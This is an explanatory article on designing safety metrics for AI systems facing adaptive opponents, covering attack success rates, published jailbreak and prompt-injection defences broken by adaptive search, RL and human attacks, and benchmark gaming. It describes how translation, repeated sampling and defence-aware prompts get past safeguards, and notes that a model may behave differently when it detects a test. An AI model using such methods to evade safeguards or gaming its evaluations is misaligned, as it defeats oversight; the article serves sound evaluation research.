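# Specifying evaluation metrics for AI systems when counter-strategies are open-ended

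## What an evaluation metric fixes and what an adapting opponent can change

An evaluation metric for an AI system is a rule that turns observations of the system into a score used to support a claim. A company might test a chat assistant on harmful requests, find that it complied with 1.5% of them, and conclude that it is hard to misuse. Developers use such scores to decide whether to release a system, and researchers use them to compare safeguards.

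Evaluators usually have to write the metric before they know who will oppose the system, how they will do it, or where people will use it. An opponent who has studied the system or the metric can then look for a counter-strategy, which is a way of choosing inputs or actions that invalidates the claim the score is meant to support. Counter-strategies are open-ended when nobody can list them in advance because people keep finding new kinds. Ways of phrasing a harmful request are open-ended in this sense, unlike the legal moves in a given chess position.

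### The choices inside a metric

The company's 1.5% depends on decisions the number doesn't show. One is the choice of the subject of measurement, the exact system the score describes. Adding a filter to a language model or changing its settings makes it a different subject. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words) as part of the configuration under test.

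The evaluator also has to define the behaviour of interest, *v*, and choose a judge to recognise it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion, as an ideal expert would apply it, from the judge that approximates it in practice, which may be a person, a program that searches for telltale phrases or another language model. Judges make mistakes, but a criterion can be worthless even if the judge applies it perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a precise rule that has nothing to do with safety, under which a response counts as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

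Any test covers some contexts and omits others. A context is everything about the situation that can affect what the system does, including its input, tools and incentives. The evaluator must also decide how to combine the results, including whether to count one try per request or the attacker's best of fifty, and whether to weight all requests equally or give more weight to the dangerous ones.

Together these choices define a quantity, and the test yields an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the participants. The claim that the new treatment is better applies to patients outside the trial, and it assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to count. A doctor who compared two-year survival under one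 treatment with three-year survival under the other would be comparing different quantities, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often make this mistake with attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In tests of AI systems, attackers can also adapt once the protocol is public, a problem the medical trial doesn't have because publishing its protocol doesn't change any patient's disease.

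### Average and worst case

Let *p(v|c)* be the chance that the system shows behaviour *v* in context *c*. If an assistant complies with a particular request in 3 runs out of 100, the estimate for that context is 0.03. The average score is

$$A = \sum_c w(c)\,p(v \mid c),$$

where the weights *w(c)* add up to 1. The evaluator fixes them, often just by deciding how many test items of each kind to include. A context that is missing from the test has weight zero.

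For the worst-case score an opponent sets the weights. Suppose the opponent has a budget *B*, meaning a limit on queries, computing power, money or expert time, and let *S(B)* be the set of strategies that the budget allows. Each strategy *s* leads to context *c* with some probability *q<sub>s</sub>(c)*. The worst-case score is

$$W(B) = \max_{s \in S(B)} \sum_c q_s(c)\,p(v \mid c).$$

Both scores add up the same chances. The difference lies in who chooses the weights, and when.

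A hypothetical assistant should refuse requests for forged invoices. A plain request succeeds 1% of the time, a request inside a role-play 2%, and a request translated into a rare language 60%. The evaluator has thought only of plain requests and role-play, and tests them equally often.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Weight in the published test | Weight after the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
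| Plain request | 1% | 1/2 | 0 |
| Role-play | 2% | 1/2 | 0 |
| Translation | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.5%** | **60%** |

The published score is accurate for the test, but an attacker who thinks of using translation succeeds at forty times that rate against the same assistant. Ten thousand more runs of the test would only make the 1.5% estimate more precise. Reporting the worst tested result instead of the average would help little, since that result is 2%. The highest success rate in a test is a lower bound on *W(B)*, and the test alone doesn't show how far below *W(B)* it is.

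Adding translation to the test may raise the average only slightly. Suppose the evaluator weights translation by how often ordinary users write in that language, say 1% of the time, and splits the remaining weight equally between plain requests and role-play. The average then rises to about 2.1%. The result also depends on the attacker's budget. If only an expensive specialist could produce the translation, *W(B)* would be 2% for an attacker who couldn't afford the specialist and 60% for one who could.

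An average over a representative sample is still a sensible measure of ordinary use when nobody picks the contexts in response to the system. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of how researchers test programs that generate text, treats average behaviour as a measure of performance and worst-case behaviour, including behaviour under attack, as a measure of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same distinction using the example of nuclear regulators, who require redundancy and several layers of defence and do not judge a plant by its expected outcome.

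The worst case is much harder to measure than the average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to cause errors, notes that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that there is no such shortcut for finding a maximum. A system that fails once in a billion cases has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random trials. The guide therefore recommends testing with a determined adversary even when evaluators expect no attack, since a system that such an adversary cannot make fail probably will not fail by chance either.

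Their own formula for robustness combines an average with a maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

Here *x* is a natural input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the classifier, and *L* is the loss, which grows with the error. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x′* whose distance *D* from *x* is below ε, so ε serves as the budget. The attacker chooses only the alteration, so the formula maximises over alterations and averages over photographs.

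*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper on how to define artificial general intelligence, raises a serious objection to worst-case scores. It argues that a guarantee over an unrestricted family of tasks is either unattainable or empty, and that adding a single hostile task brings the whole score to that task's level. In the invoice example, adding translation raises the worst case from 2% to 60%. The objection seems right as an argument against defining general competence by the worst task. It has less force for a system with real opponents, who need only one strategy that works, but it does show that a worst-case claim means little unless the evaluator specifies which strategies are in the set.

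In security research, a threat model specifies the attacker's assumed goal, access, knowledge and resources. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without it either no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works, or any experiment could. If a paper claims that its defence resists alterations up to a certain size, a successful attack with a different kind of alteration doesn't refute the claim, though it is worth knowing about and may show that the defence has little practical use. An evaluator can therefore fix a threat model in advance so that attacks outside it don't refute the resulting claim, but the claim may not cover what attackers later do.

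### The order of moves

Usually the evaluator publishes a metric, or a developer publishes a defence with its scores, and opponents then respond. If opponents had to commit first, the evaluator could observe what they did and weight those contexts accordingly, so the average would match the threat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) start from the usual order and argue that a defence should be measured against the strongest attacker, one who adapts to that particular defence. They broke twelve published defences with such attacks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an attacker who observes a system's pre-deployment certification and then switches strategy.

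Even if the developer tests again after each attack, the attacker can still adapt after the new score is published. The developer of the invoice assistant can learn of the translation strategy, train the assistant to refuse translated requests and publish a new score. The attacker then searches again, knowing about the new defence.

An evaluator must decide how much to assume the opponent knows, a question cryptographers settled long before computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher, one of which is that the system must not need secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. The requirement covers the tables, dictionaries and devices, while the key, which the correspondents can change, stays private. Kerckhoffs reasoned that too many people in an army would handle the apparatus for it to remain secret. Petitcolas (2023),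 in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's short version, "the enemy knows the system", and gives the modern form, in which security rests on the choice of keys alone.

Kerckhoffs also argued against assuming a weak opponent. Some authorities held that a cipher need only resist three or four hours of work, since battlefield orders soon lose their value. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. Attacks on AI systems can be reused in a similar way. The person who discovers the translation attack may spend weeks on it, but everyone afterwards can copy the method.

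For machine learning, Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, except for small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. Randomness that the system draws afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Real attackers may know less than this assumes, but a defence that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, while the converse does not hold.

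Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to language models. They also grant the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes an attacker. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. They therefore set *B* high. A high *B* suits a claim that a defence is sound better than a claim that it makes attacks too expensive for most people. For the second claim, the evaluator would want *W(B)* at several budgets.

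### The parties who may adapt

Attackers choose the contexts an AI system faces, for instance by rewording a request or by planting instructions in a web page that an assistant will read. Opponents in a game do something similar through their moves. When a program plays poker by a fixed policy, an opponent can study the policy and look for the counter-strategy that beats it by the most. The program's loss against the best counter-strategy is called its exploitability.

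Developers can adapt to a metric without changing the contexts, by changing the system or choosing which version to submit. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines "benchmark gaming" as strategic action to raise a model's place on a leaderboard. It treats a benchmark made of many datasets as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, so training a model on one of the datasets amounts to bribing a voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an undisclosed policy at Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. The policy let a few favoured companies test many variants in private and release only the best performer. This can distort a ranking even if no one cheats in the ordinary sense, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

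The evaluated system may itself behave differently under test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) models a system whose behaviour depends on information correlated with the evaluation, such as a regularity in the wording of test prompts. The system does not have to be certain that it is being tested, since its behaviour can depend on any reliable difference between test inputs and ordinary ones. An evaluator who sees only behaviour inside the test cannot tell whether a system is merely sensitive to such differences or uses them to pursue different objectives in different settings. In terms of the formulas, *p(v|c)* is low in contexts that look like a test and may be high in the rest.

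### Capability and propensity

Claims about AI systems differ in what they attribute to the system, and opposition affects them differently. A capability is what a system can do, and evaluators infer it from how success changes as tasks become more demanding. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A propensity is what a system tends to do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*), and evaluators infer it from how behaviour changes with incentives and other cues. Unlike with capability, too much of a propensity can harm performance as readily as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference.

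Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. It can find the most productive allocation when age and gender play no part, but its bias makes it allocate badly when they do. A capability test would miss this fault if no test case mentioned age or gender.

In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe capability tests as pushing a model to its limit and propensity tests as recording what it does by default. They add that an evaluator can prove that a model has a capability by drawing it out once, but can never prove that the model lacks it. A propensity claim is open to challenge in a different way, because it depends on the conditions its author has in mind. In this respect a propensity resembles what philosophers call a disposition, such as the fragility of a glass. "The assistant is honest" usually means that it is honest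 except in fiction, when a user asks it to play a part, and in other cases that clever users can keep finding.

Can an evaluator fix a metric in advance if an opponent will choose the contexts afterwards? Does a measure of propensity still support any prediction once there are many exceptions? What must the evaluator write down before anyone knows what scenario the system will run in?

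## Fixed lists of attacks against attackers who adapt

The obvious way to specify a security metric in advance is to store a list of attacks, test every system against it and report the attack success rate. The list is easy to reuse, and systems that face the same attacks get comparable scores. But a low rate shows resistance only to the attacks on the list, and opponents will write new ones once they have seen the defence.

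Developers add to the problem when they build defences from known attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that many such defences are trained on stored examples and rely on the model to generalise. Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant trains it on a public list of 500 role-play requests until it refuses 499 of them. The assistant's score on the list is now 0.2%, and it may well refuse new role-play requests too, but translated requests may work as well as before. In most of machine learning, a model that has partly overfitted its examples is still partly useful because new inputs tend to resemble old ones, but attackers look for inputs that don't.

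*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that test items taken from the internet often overlap with a model's training data, so a model can seem secure because it was trained on those items.

### Twelve published defences, attacked again

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported how much attack success rates rise when the attacker adapts. The twelve defences they tested guard against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email. Injection matters most for agents, systems that can use tools to send messages, change files or spend money.

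Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a hidden request to summarise in the second run. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by planted instructions.

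All the attacks follow one loop: propose candidate texts, score the system's responses, keep the best candidates and build the next ones from them.

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal derivatives to choose which fragments of text to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable on language and used one only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a second language model writes an attack, sees the response and its score, and gets five tries per session. Training then shifts that model towards whatever worked. The researchers gave it the methods section of each defence's paper.
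- The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model vary the promising ones, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- For the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks, Nasr and colleagues found that the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while their search attack succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Their fuller results show how much these rates depend on the model behind the defence. Each cell below gives the success rate of the fixed attack, followed by that of the search attack.

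| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
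| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped that model. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the bare model and 47% with Spotlighting. This suggests that Spotlighting had some effect, though the search's results vary a good deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also make the search succeed often against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

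The remaining defences did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it diverted the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

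People beat every challenge in the contest. For each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. Some of that lead comes from pooling many contestants. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differed. They also acknowledge that a detector that fails against their search may still stop a careless attacker, since they did not consider the resources an attack requires.

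### Earlier breaks and a test on a single model

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had already met this problem. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences had looked strong because they obscured the gradients that standard attacks follow. The attacks failed, but the classifiers were still vulnerable. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined more published defences and designed an attack for each.

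Against image models, an algorithm that needed little compute usually found better attacks than any person could. Nasr and colleagues observe that expert humans still routinely outdo the algorithms against language models. They judge adaptive testing of language-model defences to be in a worse state than image research was ten years earlier, because researchers now tend to run existing generic attacks without adapting them to the defence.

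The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. That version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor had. Red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest old attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Since the model was the same, the 70-point difference comes entirely from the attacks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so they didn't merely exploit quirks of the tasks used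 to develop them.

### Replications, and defences that held

Later tests mostly show a gap in the same direction, though not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a separate team, Schwinn and Geisler, also broke Circuit Breakers, reaching 100% success on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

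Some developers now run adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports five such attacks on five models, and the results vary widely between attacks. On Mistral, the defence cut one attack's success rate from 76% to 2%. Averaged over the five attacks, the rate fell from about 74% to 41%. But an attacker who can try all five will use the most effective one, and that attacker's success rate fell only from 82% to 66%. On Vicuna, that attacker's success rate fell from 94% to 88%.

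The defences that have held up best put a fixed rule outside the language model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the solution to SQL injection, in which attackers entered database commands through ordinary input fields. Programmers stopped it by setting the structure of each query before inserting the user's text, which kept the database from treating that text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the equivalent for an agent is a program that checks each action before it takes effect.

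Narisetty and colleagues tested one such program, Progent, three times on a small model. It cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weak point, a language model that updates the list of permitted actions, and its success rate was 2.6%. They acknowledge that this settles little, because they tried one hand-written attack template on one weak model, and the disguise meant to fool Progent's language model may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company builds security tools on the same approach. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

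*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proved limit on who can authorise an action with a softer defence that operates on text. In 30 scenarios, with ten tries each, no adaptive attacker got an action authorised. The text defence sometimes failed, but the attacks that got through changed only the task or the format of the answer, such as turning it into a haiku.

Nasr and colleagues left a related family of defences out of their automated tests. With these defences, the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack cannot succeed in most of the scenarios the researchers had selected. They add that such defences suit a limited range of tasks. An assistant that has to add meetings mentioned in emails to a calendar, for example, must let untrusted text influence its actions. Checking actions also does not stop a planted document from causing a misleading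 summary. The defences that held therefore support a claim closer to "no text from outside can make this agent take an action of these kinds" than to "this agent resists prompt injection". A new style of wording is less likely to overturn this narrower claim.

### Vague goals and unlimited attacks

The workshop paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from image classifiers to language models made an already difficult measurement harder. With images, researchers could specify exactly what an attacker wanted (a wrong label) and what the attacker could do, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Even that narrow problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

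A language model has no single task to protect, so the attacker's goal becomes "harmful" output, which people judge differently and automated judges often misjudge. The set of permitted attacks usually has no limit, since any input might produce a violation, and some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Without a limit, it is unclear what should count as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing. Older principled defences also no longer work, because they relied on knowing how much an attacker could change an input.

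Rando and colleagues acknowledge opposing views. One is that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid a behaviour in all contexts, whereas a classifier has to give the right label in each. Another is that layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice. They advise researchers to separate two purposes. A paper meant to demonstrate a real and immediate danger can use a loose definition of harm, while one that aims at scientific understanding should study a formal problem small enough to define.

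Their complaint about goals applies to jailbreaks more than to injections. In AgentDojo a program can check whether the agent sent the file or moved the money, so the rise from 11% to 81% that CAISI reported doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what is harmful. The complaint about the attack space applies to both, because even when an injection has a precise goal, nobody can list all the wordings that might achieve it.

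### Fixing the procedure and regenerating the attacks

If a list of attacks goes stale, an evaluator can keep the same procedure for producing attacks and use it to generate new ones for each test. A dynamic benchmark automates this. Zhang and colleagues propose one in which a language model turns safety guidelines into forbidden requests, builds scenarios around them, judges the tested model's replies and revises the scenarios until one works. Another component compares successive attempts and tries a different approach when they become repetitive.

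A program can repeat the same procedure on every system, but it may miss what a person would find. In *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) distinguish inventing new ways to manipulate a system from tuning known ones, and write that only humans had managed invention so far. The search attack on MELON is a modest counterexample, because the program, given a description of the defence, came up with text that told the agent to behave differently during the second run. Still, it failed on nearly a third of the scenarios that people in the contest solved.

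Public contests bring in attackers who adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers the same contest, recommends contests especially for models that already resist the known fixed attacks.

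Within one contest, the comparison between models is reasonably fair because the organisers hid the models' names and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of them. Comparing success rates from different challenges is riskier. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 43.7% succeeded against it with the Spotlighting defence. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, or the two challenges may have drawn different attempts.

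### When a score moves between two dates

Regenerating the attacks makes it harder to compare scores over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when models are tested on different generated sets, one set may be harder than the other, and they look for a measure that corrects for difficulty. The same problem arises when an evaluator tests one product twice with a new set each time.

Suppose that a contest in January finds a 10% success rate against the invoice assistant, and another in July, against an updated version, also finds 10%. It looks as if nothing has happened. But imagine that the evaluator could also have set each group of attackers on the other version, with these results:

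| | January attackers | July attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **January version** | **10%** | 40% |
| **July version** | 2% | **10%** |

Only the figures in bold are public. In this case the assistant improved a great deal and so did the attackers. If all four figures had been 10%, neither would have changed, and the published scores would have been the same. Writing *R(s, a)* for the success rate of attackers *a* against system *s*, the change between the dates is

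$$R(s_2,a_2)-R(s_1,a_1)=\big[R(s_2,a_1)-R(s_1,a_1)\big]+\big[R(s_2,a_2)-R(s_2,a_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new system, here −8 points, and the second is the effect of the new attackers, here +8. An evaluator could equally well change the attackers first and the system second, which gives +30 for the attackers and −30 for the system. The developer's work therefore cut the success rate by 8 points against the old attackers or by 30 against the new ones, and the two published scores aren't enough to calculate either number.

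The missing figures are hard to get. People who learned new tricks in the spring can't go back to attacking as they did in January. An evaluator can freeze an automated attacker, but developers may then tune their systems to resist that program. The January version of the system may also no longer be available, since providers often update hosted models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note.

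A partial solution is to keep an anchor set, a frozen collection of attacks that the evaluator reruns on every new system alongside fresh ones. Dziemian and colleagues built something close to this from 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their contest. When rerun, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Differences in attackers' skill cannot explain the gap, because the attacks were the same.

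The newer model is better at resisting these attacks, even though the comparison is biased towards it because some attacks in the set were selected because they had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. There are at most 369 such attacks, since the organisers took no more than nine per model in each of 41 scenarios. Even if all 369 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none had worked on its successor, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 36% of the time against the older model and 19% against the newer one.

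Gemini 3 Pro might not do as well against people trying to break it. An anchor set keeps the attacks written in January, but the people who wrote them would have changed their methods when they met the July version. In the invoice example, the stored attacks might succeed 0.5% of the time, when the people who wrote them would have succeeded 2% of the time. This happened in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, where an upgraded model did much better on old attacks, but new ones then succeeded against it.

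The results also depend on which models the stored attacks originally broke. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in the contest, succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Most of the set came from the weaker models, and the full set succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. As models improve, nearly all of them will score close to zero on a set like this, and the evaluator will have to add harder attacks and start a new series.

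Anchor attacks also have to stay secret. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of theirs from the public, but they gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. If a laboratory's next model does better on the set, the model may have learned those particular attacks. The full data went to the British and American government institutes, which could run the test without showing developers the attacks.

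An evaluator can also keep one old model fixed and have new contestants attack it alongside the current ones. The old model should be open-weight, so that nobody can silently update it. A rise in the success rate of attacks on it then shows that the attackers have improved. In the invoice example, this test would supply the 40%. It works only if contestants try as hard against the old model as against the new ones, so the organisers would have to offer comparable prizes for both.

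## Attack success rates and the effort behind them

A model that refuses a request once may comply on the fiftieth try. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as the system, and two rates are hard to compare unless evaluators state how much effort went into each.

### What the rate estimates

The quantity behind an attack success rate is a probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues define from three parts. The success criterion *s* equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the distribution *D* supplies the attackers' goals, and the conditions state such things as what the attackers know and how they build their attacks. For an attacker who gets one try at each goal, the probability is

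$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim D}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big],$$

where *P* is a request and *L(P)* is the system's response. The test itself uses a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*.

Two attack success rates can be used to compare systems or attacks if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each test estimates its probability well. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity.

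An attack success rate is usually the share of goals an attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that work. If an attacker tries fifty wordings of a request for a forged invoice and one works, researchers will often record one success for one goal. Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts instead in their contest, which is one reason its rates look so low compared with those from automated attacks.

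Studies also differ on whether the attacker may use a different method for each goal. Suppose an attacker has two templates, each working on a different half of the goals. Choosing the better template for each goal gives a success rate of 100%, while using one template for all of them gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers that use the same term, "Top-1", for both calculations.

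The choice of requests can also make a comparison misleading. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests that were supposed to violate companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rate against two OpenAI models in this category.

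Comparing categories of harm is risky even when every request is harmful, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A model may do worse on crime than on hate speech because the crime requests were harder to recognise as harmful. The comparison makes more sense if both sets come from what people ask a deployed system, but it then shows which kind of harm occurs more often in use, not which kind the model is more vulnerable to in general.

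### One try and many

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues describe comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Their own attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It collects 8 responses from each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picks the most promising one, and the attack succeeds if the judge accepts it. The other attack, GCG, uses 500 steps to optimise a string of characters to add to the request, then takes a single response. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

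The first figure estimates how often at least one response in 392 succeeds, and the second how often one response does. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate strings it produced.

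The formula applies to a single goal. Across many goals, the result also depends on how the chances of success are distributed among them. The table shows this for three hypothetical systems, each with an average success rate of 1% per try.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
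| 100% for one goal in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

No single number can replace the full curve of success rate against number of tries. A single-try test cannot distinguish these systems, although an attacker who keeps trying would achieve almost every goal against the first and almost none against the third. For a given average success rate, repeated tries help the attacker most when every goal has the same chance of success.

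Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment, taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature because many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Other requests succeeded less often, so the single-response rate hardly changed.

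Repetition alone can match an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. A new jailbreak that gets many tries per goal should at least beat plain repetition.

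*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B gave no successful answers to 50 harmful requests when each was asked once. When each was asked 100 times, it gave at least one successful answer to half of them, according to a judge based on another language model.

They also showed that the number of tries can change which attack looks better. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction template called DeepInception by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per goal and the template only one. When each was allowed at most five, the template led by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

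Some attackers need a method that works every time, for instance because they plan to build a service on it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a goal as achieved only if all *k* tries succeed. In ten tries, a method that works 90% of the time almost always succeeds at least once, but it succeeds all ten times only 35% of the time.

The formula for repeated tries leaves out how attackers and providers react to earlier tries. Attackers learn from refusals, which can make later tries more effective. A provider that detects misuse may also ban an account after twenty suspicious requests. The success rate at 1,000 tries then matters only for attackers who can keep opening accounts.

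### Errors by the judge

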